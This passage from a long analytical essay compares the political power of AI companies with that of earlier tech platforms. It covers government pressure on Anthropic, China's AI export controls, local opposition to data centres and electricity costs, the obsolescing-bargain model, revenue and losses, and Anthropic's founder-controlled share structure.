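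Intel was in financial trouble and does not develop leading AI models, so its case is a limited guide to what OpenAI would accept. The government's stake in Intel gives it a financial interest in the company's success more than day-to-day control. That interest could make officials reluctant to regulate Intel harshly, but the way they obtained the stake shows how much pressure a president can put on a firm even when no law requires the firm to comply.

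Officials also test AI models before release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a new federal institute examine their models for dangers such as helping users carry out cyberattacks. The Trump administration kept the institute under a new name, and in a June 2026 order the administration asked for early access to the most advanced models. By contrast, no regulator examined new versions of Facebook's news feed before users saw them.

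Testing lets officials learn early what models can do. It also gives the firms regular contact with the security agencies and an argument to use with legislators who want binding rules. The testing is voluntary, as is the accord the White House made with the industry in September, but a firm that saw what happened to Anthropic may hesitate to refuse a request.

### The Chinese comparison

China's government had established its authority over technology companies before the present AI boom. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the shopping company Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks they halted what was set to be the largest share sale in history, by Alibaba's payments affiliate, Ant Group. In 2021 the authorities fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market position, and Ma largely disappeared from public life for a time.

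Chinese AI firms work under the same authority. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and since August 2023 companies have had to complete a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. When AI firms were starting out, platforms in the United States could still turn down requests from security agencies, but AI firms in China had much less freedom to refuse.

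On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but could still serve foreigners through a website or an app. Technology already released as open source would be exempt. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register such exports in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

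American export controls have mostly covered chips. A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have extended them to the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. If China adopts its draft, a Chinese developer will need the state's approval for some of its foreign business, as Nvidia needs American approval to export some of its chips.

The United States and China differ most in what a firm can do after the government turns against it. Anthropic explained its refusal to the press, sued in two courts and won in one of them, and kept selling Claude to its other customers. Alibaba accepted its fine and publicly thanked the regulators.

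### Protection for the industry and punishment for a firm

Some people think national security makes AI firms stronger because the state needs them. They argue that if the United States must have better AI than China, officials should protect the companies that build it from burdensome laws at home and from foreign regulators. The industry shortens this argument to "we must beat China".

Much of the evidence for this view concerns the tech platforms rather than AI firms. In June 2025 Canada cancelled a digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The tax would have fallen mainly on platform companies such as Google and Amazon. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate hearing, which a photographer captured, included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. That argument is stronger for AI firms, because the armed forces use their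 products and never needed Facebook in the same way. But it is hard to say how much it explains their light regulation, since Trump prefers light regulation for other industries too.

An AI firm could still say no to the government in 2026, though it faced much harsher consequences than Google did in 2018. The government never made Anthropic supply Claude on its terms. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, the company kept its two limits, and a court struck down the broadest sanctions. These facts count against the view of other observers that the state now commands these companies and punishes those that refuse, although Anthropic's exclusion and the pressure on Intel fit that view well.

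The cases make more sense together if the government needs several good AI developers but can do without any particular one. It can then protect the industry from regulation and still punish a single firm, and the military loses less from the punishment when the developers are more evenly matched. Officials who needed Anthropic as badly as the first view implies would probably have accepted two limits that had caused no recorded trouble for two years. They also would not have spent months exchanging contract drafts if they could have commanded the company.

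A company that expects to bargain with the president over contracts or export licences has a reason not to criticise him in public. The employees and trade associations that supported Anthropic warned about this. Platform companies also wanted to stay on good terms with presidents, but fewer of their plans depended on it. An AI firm may therefore gain influence with the agencies that use its models but lose some of its freedom to oppose the administration on other issues.

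### Whether Apple would fare as Anthropic did

Apple's dispute with the government differed from Anthropic's partly because of the kind of request. In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to build software for an investigation, so it had to persuade a judge before Apple had to do anything. The Pentagon was a customer deciding what to buy, so it could act first, and Anthropic had to go to court afterwards. If the FBI wanted Apple to unlock a phone today, it would still have to persuade a judge first.

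A dispute over a Pentagon contract would differ from the San Bernardino case. If Apple refused a contract term that the secretary considered essential, the appeals court's reading of the 2018 law could cover its phones at least as easily as it covered Claude. Apple controls the software on its phones through regular updates, which probably gives it more influence over a product in use than Anthropic has over a model that the Pentagon has already installed. Congress passed the 2018 law two years after the San Bernardino case, and the older law would have been a poor fit because it required an adversary.

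Apple's customers would protect it better than the law would. Officials, soldiers, employees of military contractors and a very large number of voters carry iPhones. A ban on commercial dealings with Apple would disrupt far more people's lives than the ban on Anthropic did, and they would know whom to blame. Uber had this kind of platform power in New York, and it would probably make a secretary hesitate before announcing such a broad ban. Anthropic had less of this power because Claude's users could switch to another chatbot and most Americans had never heard of Amodei.

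The president matters as well. Barack Obama's administration fought Apple in court but did not tell agencies to stop buying its phones. Trump alone doesn't explain the contrast, because Google left Project Maven during his first term and suffered no comparable punishment. But he has been much readier to use contracts and licences against companies in his second term. One dispute under one administration therefore can't show how much of Anthropic's treatment was due to AI. A later president might leave alone the next firm that refuses, but would inherit the appeals court's ruling if it survives.

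Apple has been more accommodating lately. In October 2025 the Justice Department asked it to remove ICEBlock, an app that let people report sightings of immigration agents, and Apple took it out of its store the same day.

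## Data centres, electricity and permits

A president can hurt an AI firm by withholding a contract or an export licence, and a county board can hurt one by voting against a data centre. Platform companies seldom had to ask for such a vote in their early years. Uber entered a city by recruiting drivers and switching on its app, and Google and Facebook could sign up everyone in a town without owning anything there.

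Google opened a large data centre at The Dalles, Oregon, in 2006, and Facebook chose a site in the same state a few years later. But they needed few such sites at first, and a town's refusal to host one hardly affected their services. Amazon needed more land, for warehouses and offices, and it suffered one of the clearest local defeats of the platform era. In February 2019 it abandoned a plan to bring 25,000 jobs to Queens, New York, after unions and local politicians objected, although the mayor and the governor supported the project.

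AI firms need much bigger data centres than tech platforms do. OpenAI and its partners planned their first Stargate site, at Abilene in Texas, to use about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the average demand of a million American homes. A firm that cannot get enough computing power has to ration its product or train smaller models than its rivals do.

### What one large site needs

A developer usually starts by finding farmland or an old industrial site near a power line. If the land is not zoned for industry, a city council or county board has to rezone it, normally after a public hearing. In some places, residents can force a referendum on the decision.

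The utility and the grid operator then study whether the local lines and substations can carry the load. If they can't, the developer may have to pay for new ones and wait years for them. A utility that wants to build a power station to supply the site generally needs a state commission's approval, and a developer that builds its own gas plant needs an air permit.

Many data centres evaporate water to cool their equipment, which gives the local water supplier a say. Most developers also want tax breaks. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Good Jobs First that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost the state almost $3.3 billion.

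| What the site needs | Who can usually refuse it | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Land zoned for the purpose | City council or county board, sometimes the voters | Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four rezonings |
| Grid connection | Utility or grid operator, under state or federal rules | Texas began an audit of up to 300 projects |
| Power supply and environmental permits | State utility commission and environmental regulators | Texas stopped reviewing permits for data centres for some months |
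| Water | Local water supplier or a state agency | Grove City, Ohio, required a public vote on projects using over 500,000 gallons a day |
| Tax terms | Local governments and the state legislature | Maine ended its tax incentives for data centres |

The developer needs nearly all of these approvals, and the officials who grant them answer to different people. Uber had to win over only the mayor and the council to stop New York's cap in 2015, whereas a data centre developer may satisfy the governor, the utility and the council and still lose a referendum.

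*Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that governments from Alaska to Florida are also increasingly acting before a developer has proposed anything. A county that bans data centres in advance doesn't put construction workers out of work or lose existing tax revenue. German taxi companies had a similar advantage when they challenged Uber before it had many riders.

### How quickly opinion changed

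Gallup first asked Americans about local data centres in March 2026. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% were against building one in their area, including 48% who were strongly against it. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never gone above 63% since Gallup began asking about it in 2001.

Polls for Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate, had found opinion on data centres evenly divided only months earlier. Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* gives the results for August 2025 and for a survey in the first half of 2026.

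| Pollster | When | Against a local data centre | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | August 2025 | 42% | 43% |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | 49% | 21% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 71% | About 25% |
| Heatmap | First half of 2026 | 71% | 21% |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | 61% | 14% |

TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* reports that opposition in Heatmap's poll had reached 75% by mid-August. Annenberg's figures are lower than Gallup's partly because Annenberg let people choose neither side, which a quarter of them did in the summer. Annenberg asked the same question both times, so its 12-point rise in four months is better evidence of change than the gap between two pollsters.

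People had mixed views about what data centres do for a community. In January, Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* found that 38% of adults thought data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs and 6% thought mostly good. But more people thought they were good than bad for local jobs (25% to 15%) and local tax revenue (23% to 12%). Among those who had heard a lot about data centres, 67% thought they were bad for energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. People who already object to a project may read more about it, so this doesn't prove that information turns people against data centres.

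Half of the data centre opponents Gallup surveyed cited the use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth cited the quality of life nearby. Few gave AI itself as the reason. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found that Americans' expectations of AI barely changed while their opposition to data centres was rising.

University of Virginia researchers came to a different conclusion after an experiment comparing reactions to data centres, warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports their conclusion that people judge a data centre as part of the AI industry but judge the other three as facilities. Both findings could be right. Dislike of AI was already common in early 2026, and a proposal to build a data centre nearby may have given people a way to act on it.

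Most awkwardly for AI firms, Annenberg found that 60% of heavy AI users opposed a local data centre, almost the same as the 64% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Airbnb's guests could not help it in New York because they lived elsewhere. Many ChatGPT users do live in the county where a developer wants to build, but most of them would still oppose the data centre.

### Cancelled projects and statewide pauses

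Several organisations count the projects that local opposition has stopped, and their totals differ a lot.

| Who counted | Period in 2026 | What they counted | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
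| Heatmap | July–September | Cancelled | | About $130 billion |
| Heatmap | January–September | Cancelled | | At least $260 billion |

The first two rows come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*. Relae, a climate company, counted 16 stopped projects in the first quarter of 2026, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

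Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) estimates that developers cancelled about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026. Heatmap thinks its total of more than $260 billion is too low, since only about 60% of projects disclose their cost. But such totals may also exaggerate the damage, because developers often consider several sites for one data centre and may build a cancelled project elsewhere.

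Local opposition has so far made data centres slower and more expensive to build, but it hasn't come close to ending the boom. *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*, from the market-data company Industrial Info Resources, reported in October that new building was still increasing. The company was tracking 3,146 American projects worth about $3 trillion that developers planned to start between 2026 and 2030, according to *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan*.

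Most restrictions are local. By Heatmap's count, more than 530 counties and municipalities had restricted or banned data centres by the late summer of 2026. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November. Nine of those 40 measures were non-binding. Most such measures reach the ballot where people already object to a project, so the result overstates national support for limits. It still gives council members little reason to offer to host a data centre.

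Three states show how far governors have been willing to go:

- **New York.** The legislature passed a bill with a one-year moratorium on 4 June. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul used an executive order to halt new projects of more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects, at a time when large electricity users were seeking connections for over 12 gigawatts (Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, has the details). Some lawmakers think the order is too weak, and Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, reported on 2 December that a stricter bill was on its way to her desk.
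- **Texas.** On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals until the state had audited the data centres seeking to join its grid. The audit covered up to 300 projects, but many others escaped it, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). State regulators were reviewing environmental permits again by 18 November, as Rains (2026), in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, reported. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, had urged him to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet.
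- **Maine.** Legislators approved an 18-month pause on projects above 20 megawatts. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April because they would not exempt a redevelopment in the town of Jay, but the state did end its tax incentives. The incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause.

Texas matters most for the comparison with the platforms. The state has welcomed data centres with generous tax terms, and Abbott is a Republican ally of President Trump. Yet even he found it useful to be seen stopping data centres in an election year, though the pause on permits lasted only a few months.

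### Whether data centres raise electricity bills

Mike Greenfield, whose firm conducts Heatmap's polls, told Pluribus News that the growing opposition was mostly about energy costs. The evidence that data centres raise other people's bills is good in some regions and weak in others.

The strongest argument against data centres is the rise in electricity costs in the area served by PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations for being available when demand is highest. The total bill rose from $2.2 billion for the year starting in June 2024 to $14.7 billion for the next one. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the second bill to existing and expected data centres. Households pay part of the bill, even those with no data centre nearby.

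But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared states between 2019 and 2024 and found that prices tended to rise less where electricity demand had grown more. A grid has large fixed costs, so everyone else's share can fall when a new customer uses spare capacity on existing lines and power stations, but PJM had little spare capacity. A data centre is therefore more likely to raise bills where the utility has to build new capacity to serve it, and developers increasingly want to build in such places.

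The rules for sharing costs also matter. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators required new data centres in one utility's area to pay for at least 85% of the power they had reserved, for up to 12 years, even if they used less. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the costs it causes. It also promised not to seek cuts in local property taxes. Both steps address the objection that Greenfield thinks matters most, though not complaints about noise or water.

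### What Washington can speed up

Trump wants data centres built quickly. In July 2025 he ordered federal agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large ones and offer federal land for them. That October his energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to write national rules for connecting very large electricity users to the interstate grid, a matter that states had mostly handled.

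These measures help with grid connections and federal permits, but they don't require counties to rezone farmland for data centres. Trump has mostly tried to persuade communities. According to TechRadar, he wrote that they should refuse data centres only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". On 29 September he took a softer line, promising that the companies would make "massive contributions to communities" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

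Congress could go further by limiting the grounds on which local governments can refuse data centres, as it did for mobile phone masts in 1996, when it barred them from using fears about radio emissions as a reason for rejection. That would take a new law, and after the midterms some leading House Democrats were calling for a national moratorium instead.

### Investment that officials would miss

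Data centres give the AI industry structural power that Google and Facebook mostly lacked, because officials now have a great deal of investment to lose. In October 2026 Fortune put planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total of up to about $740 billion compares with about $410 billion for the same four companies in 2025. By late October, they and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. That figure includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, and it is separate from the $3 trillion of American building projects that Industrial Info Resources tracks.

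Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software made up about 4% of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. The growth figure needs care because the United States imports much of the equipment, which reduces what the spending adds to American output. Furman also thought that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have led to more growth elsewhere. But a president facing an election is unlikely to let AI investment fall in the hope of that growth.

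In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing to fund AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system, Reuters reported. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and financing of that kind makes trouble at one company more likely to spread to others. If pension funds and banks would lose heavily from a slump in AI, officials have another reason to avoid causing one.

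Debt weakens the companies in local negotiations, though. A developer paying interest can't wait two years for a council to change its mind, and the chips it has ordered become more outdated with each month of delay.

Structural power therefore works much better on a president than on a county board. Growth and share prices benefit the whole country, while the noise and power lines affect one place. A finished data centre also employs few people for its cost. The industry's trade association told Pluribus News that it supports 5.5 million American jobs, but that national figure includes far more than data centre staff. Construction unions are a more useful ally, because their members live near the sites and vote there. TechRadar reported that unions had generally been more favourable to data centres than other groups.

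### Before and after the money is sunk

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described how an investor's bargaining position changes over time. A mining company deciding where to dig can choose among countries, so governments offer it low taxes. Once the company has paid for a mine, it can't move it, and the government can demand better terms. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Chile nationalised its big American-owned copper mines in 1971.

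The same thing could happen to a data centre. Suppose a developer would spend $3 billion on the building, cooling and substation for a site in one county. This excludes the chips, which the developer could move. Over its life, the site would earn $3.9 billion more than it costs to run, in today's money, for a profit of $900 million. The developer's next-best site, in another county, would make a profit of $700 million. If the developer built at the first site and later left, it could sell what remained for $500 million.

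| | Before building | After building |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer gains by choosing or keeping this site | $900 million | $3.9 billion |
| What it gains by going elsewhere | $700 million | $500 million + $700 million = $1.2 billion |
| The most the county could demand | $200 million | $2.7 billion |

The most the county can demand rises by $2.5 billion, the part of the building cost that the developer could not recover. Before construction, the county might ask for money for schools, quieter fans or a cooling system that reuses its water. Voters in Perry, Ohio, voted in November to require developers of very large data centres to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. After construction, the county could refuse an expansion, enforce noise limits more strictly or let a tax break expire.

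In practice, no American county could take $2.7 billion. The Constitution requires compensation when a government seizes property, state laws limit local taxes, and a developer that knows Vernon's argument will insist on a long tax agreement before it starts building. A county that demanded too much from one company would also deter the next. The example is a better guide to the direction of the shift in bargaining power than to its size.

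Bans in one place also help officials in another. If moratoria elsewhere cut the profit at the developer's next-best site from $700 million to $300 million, the most that this county could demand before construction would rise from $200 million to $600 million. A governor who still welcomes data centres can therefore demand more from developers when New York and its neighbours refuse them.

Events in the United States so far only partly fit Vernon's account. The governments he wrote about wanted the mines and tried to get more out of them later. Many American communities use their strongest powers at the beginning, to keep data centres out. In April 2026, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed four council members who had backed a $6 billion project. An official who expects the same treatment may turn down even a generous offer, because the benefits would arrive after the next election.

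### Chips, moving elsewhere and private power

Chips wear out or become outdated much sooner than a copper mine does. Technology companies generally spread the cost of their servers over five or six years, and in an AI data centre the chips usually cost more than the building. Every few years the owner has to decide whether to put new chips in the same place. The owner is therefore less tied to one place than Vernon's mining companies were, because it can wind down an old site while it builds a new one.

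The county may instead come to depend on the data centres. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, gets a large share of its tax revenue from the computers inside them. If the owners stopped replacing those computers, the county would have to cut services or raise taxes on its residents. A utility that has built lines and power stations for one customer similarly depends on that customer, which is why Ohio's regulators demanded long payment commitments. But newer chips often need more power and cooling, so an owner who upgrades may have to ask the utility and the council for permission again.

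Companies can also threaten to build elsewhere. Training doesn't have to happen near a model's users, so a developer can choose among many states before it builds. Leaving the country is harder. OpenAI and its partners announced a large project in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, but a project there depends on American permission to export the chips. A company that moved abroad to escape a county board would therefore depend more on the president. A firm that wants a large site running next year also can't easily move the project from Texas to a country where nobody has started building the power lines.

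A company that builds its own power station avoids some of the wait for a grid connection. xAI brought gas turbines to its site in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and ran some before it had air permits, while residents and environmental groups protested about pollution. The county's health department approved 15 of them in July 2025. Private power may also answer the complaint about household bills, but it puts turbines beside people's homes and brings in another regulator. A developer that withdraws would also leave more behind, unless it can sell or move the turbines.

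### Who signs the deal

A developer or cloud company, rather than the AI firm, often bargains with the county. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe built the site, Oracle rents it, and OpenAI uses the computers. Amazon built a large complex near New Carlisle, Indiana, for Anthropic's models.

Cloud companies hold much of the structural power, as people who think Big Tech is still in charge would expect. Amazon can offer Indiana's governor another data centre or a warehouse, and if Anthropic stopped using Amazon's computers there, Amazon could rent them to somebody else. Anthropic would have less to offer the governor, but it would lose computing capacity if the state turned against Amazon.

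Residents don't always know who is behind a project, because developers often use subsidiaries with unfamiliar names and ask officials to sign confidentiality agreements. Relae listed transparency among the main themes in the disputes it tracked. Secrecy may help a developer buy land cheaply, but it makes the developer's later promises harder for residents to believe.

An AI firm that wants to repair its reputation has limited control over what the owners of the data centres it rents do. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to cover the increases in consumers' electricity prices caused by data centres that partners build specifically for it. For computing power it rents in existing data centres, it said only that it was exploring ways to deal with the effect on prices.

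## How fast AI wealth is growing and how much of it reaches politics

Anthropic's revenue rose from about $400 million in 2024 to more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much faster than any of the tech platforms grew. It can now afford to pay part of other people's electricity bills. But its political influence may not grow nearly as fast, because technology companies have always spent a tiny part of their revenue on politics.

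### Revenue since the first sale

In the table, a company's first year is the calendar year in which it first sold something. Amounts are in 2025 dollars, except those for 2026. Google's and Facebook's figures come from their public filings. Anthropic's come from its prospectus, as described in Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026) and AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, so its figures come from the press and are less certain.

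| Year of sales | Google (from 1999) | Facebook (from 2004) | OpenAI (from 2020) | Anthropic (from 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | $36 million | $15 million | Not known | About $400 million |
| Third | $160 million | $80 million | About $30 million | $4.6 billion |
| Fourth | $790 million | $240 million | About $1 billion | $33.2 billion in nine months |
| Fifth | $2.6 billion | $410 million | $3.8 billion | |
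| Sixth | $5.4 billion | $1.2 billion | About $13 billion | |
| Seventh | $10.1 billion | $2.9 billion | About $17 billion in six months | |

In nine months of its fourth year of sales, Anthropic earned an amount that Google didn't reach in a full year until 2008, its tenth year of sales. OpenAI's lead over Google is much smaller. In its sixth year of sales, it earned a little over twice what Google had in its sixth.

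The starting point also makes OpenAI's growth look faster, because it leaves out the more than four years of research the company did before it sold anything. Counting from each company's founding, OpenAI earned about $13 billion in its eleventh year, 2025, while Google earned nearly $33 billion in its eleventh. Anthropic is far ahead of both platforms by either count, so the claim that AI firms get rich faster than platforms did depends a good deal on Anthropic.

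### Why OpenAI's figure fell from $70 billion to $50 billion

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $70 billion. Annualised revenue is an estimate that projects the sales of a recent period, often one month, over a full year. In October the figure turned out to be about $50 billion. The gap came from different ways of counting sales through cloud companies, not from a loss of customers (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*).

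When a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. American accounting rules allow both methods, depending on which company controls the relationship with the customer and has to deliver the service. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two firms.

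The table above therefore shows somewhat more revenue for Anthropic than OpenAI's method would. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). If the cloud companies kept 20% of those sales, for example, OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's total by about a tenth. That would hardly change the comparison with Google, which also counts the full price of advertisements on its partners' websites.

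Annualised figures also depend on which months they are based on. OpenAI's actual revenue from July to September was $10 billion, or $40 billion a year, but September was a better month than July, so a rate based on September alone would probably be higher. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company expected to reach a rate of $70 billion a year by the end of the year. But such growth can slow quickly, as Anthropic's did in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Extending the table by a few years is therefore a risky way to predict an AI firm's political power.

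### Companies that lose money

Google made its first annual profit in 2001 and Facebook in 2009, each before it was spending $1 million a year on lobbying. OpenAI is already well known in Washington but is far from making a profit. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, put its operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The same report shows that OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third.

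Anthropic is close to breaking even on its ordinary business. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Most of its $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026 is an accounting entry. Anthropic had raised money with notes that investors could turn into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss of $94 billion, although it had paid nobody that money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), written a few days before the third-quarter loss came out, called the company profitable because its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year.

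A company can lose money and still win political fights. Uber was losing a lot of money when it beat Bill de Blasio in 2015, and its investors in effect paid for the campaign. But a company that depends on investors has to keep persuading them to fund it. In November OpenAI was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off a stock market listing until at least 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A bill that might delay its next model could make that fundraising harder, whereas Google in 2004 could have relied on its own profits while it waited out a hostile bill.

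Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing, including $70 billion within twelve months. In September, when the total was $518 billion, Anthropic had to pay about 80% of it regardless of how much computing it used, according to Almazora. These commitments give the company a strong motive to oppose laws that would reduce demand for AI. They also make it more expensive for Anthropic to give up a large customer on principle, as it did with the Pentagon.

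### Company money, personal fortunes and investors' money

American law treats a company's money differently from its founders'. A company can hire lobbyists, buy advertisements and fund campaign groups, but since 1907 it has been barred from giving money to federal candidates. A company with a federal contract can't give to a federal super PAC either. That restriction may matter more for AI firms than it did for Facebook, because AI firms want to sell to the government.

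The ban on political contributions by contractors doesn't apply to executives spending their own money. Individuals can give a candidate up to $3,500 per election and a super PAC as much as they like. They can also buy a newspaper, start a think tank or run for office without a board's approval. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has spent his own money on politics.

Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). For its stock market listing in November 2026, the company priced its shares at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Each of its seven founders owns about 240 million shares, so at that price each stake was worth about $20 billion on paper, and all seven about $139 billion. The shares opened the next morning at $111.50, which added almost $7 billion to each founder's stake (Constantin, 2026,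 *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

A fortune of $20 billion is not unusual for a platform founder. Mark Zuckerberg's stake in Facebook was worth about $19 billion when the company listed in 2012, or $27 billion in 2025 dollars. Larry Page and Sergey Brin each had much less, around $3.3 billion, when Google listed in 2004. Anthropic differs more from the platforms in how many people became rich at once. It had 5,300 employees at the end of September, and many of them own shares. Some joined because they worried about AI, and they may give to causes that other shareholders would strongly oppose.

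Investors who spend money on politics have interests of their own. A venture capital fund with stakes in dozens of AI startups has reason to oppose any rule that is expensive for small companies, even one that OpenAI or Anthropic could easily afford. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and competitors, so they will sometimes want laws that Anthropic doesn't.

The new public shareholders probably won't organise, but they still matter to politicians. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, the most any company has ever raised in one, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). As pension and index funds buy such shares, a law that lowered their price would also reduce voters' savings. This is a form of structural power that private companies lack, and OpenAI won't have it in the same way until it lists.

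### Founders who can give away their shares and keep their votes

In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, the company set out five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | At most 49.9% between them on most matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
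| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders can use their 50.1% only if most of them agree. Otherwise, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. One of the trust's five seats was empty in October. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The trust's share has no end date, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and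 employees together to overrule the trust, and he expects the founders to run the company indefinitely.

Google and Facebook gave their founders control in a simpler way. The founders held shares with ten votes each, while the public bought shares with one. Zuckerberg had more than half of Facebook's votes after the listing, but he would lose the extra votes if he sold his shares or gave them away. In December 2015 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. The following year Facebook proposed a new class of non-voting shares so that he could do this and stay in control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017.

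Anthropic's founders can give away most of their equity and still have a say over the controlling vote, an arrangement Zuckerberg sought but failed to get. Each has pledged to give away 80%, and by Lichtenberg's account they could give away 98% without losing that say. They arranged this before the public could buy shares, so investors who objected could stay away and had no grounds to feel cheated. Investors bid the price up by a third on the first morning.

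This affects the company's politics as well as its finances. Shareholders who wanted Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms, or to stop asking for AI regulation, could not outvote the founders. Nor could shareholders stop the founders from taking up a political cause for selfish reasons.

The pledges may not reduce the founders' influence much either. At the offer price, 80% of the founders' seven stakes is worth about $112 billion. American charities cannot legally support candidates, but they can pay for research, journalism and the training of officials. A founder would give up a great deal of potential influence over AI policy by donating $16 billion to malaria charities, but might gain influence by putting the same sum into a foundation that studies AI policy. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million non-voting shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into what it calls a Public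 Benefit Fund.

OpenAI's charitable wealth could be larger still. After the company restructured in October 2025, a non-profit foundation held about 26% of it. New investors have probably reduced that share, but even a fifth of a company worth $1.25 trillion would be $250 billion, several times the Gates Foundation's endowment. Google and Facebook had no comparable charity among their largest owners when they first became politically important.

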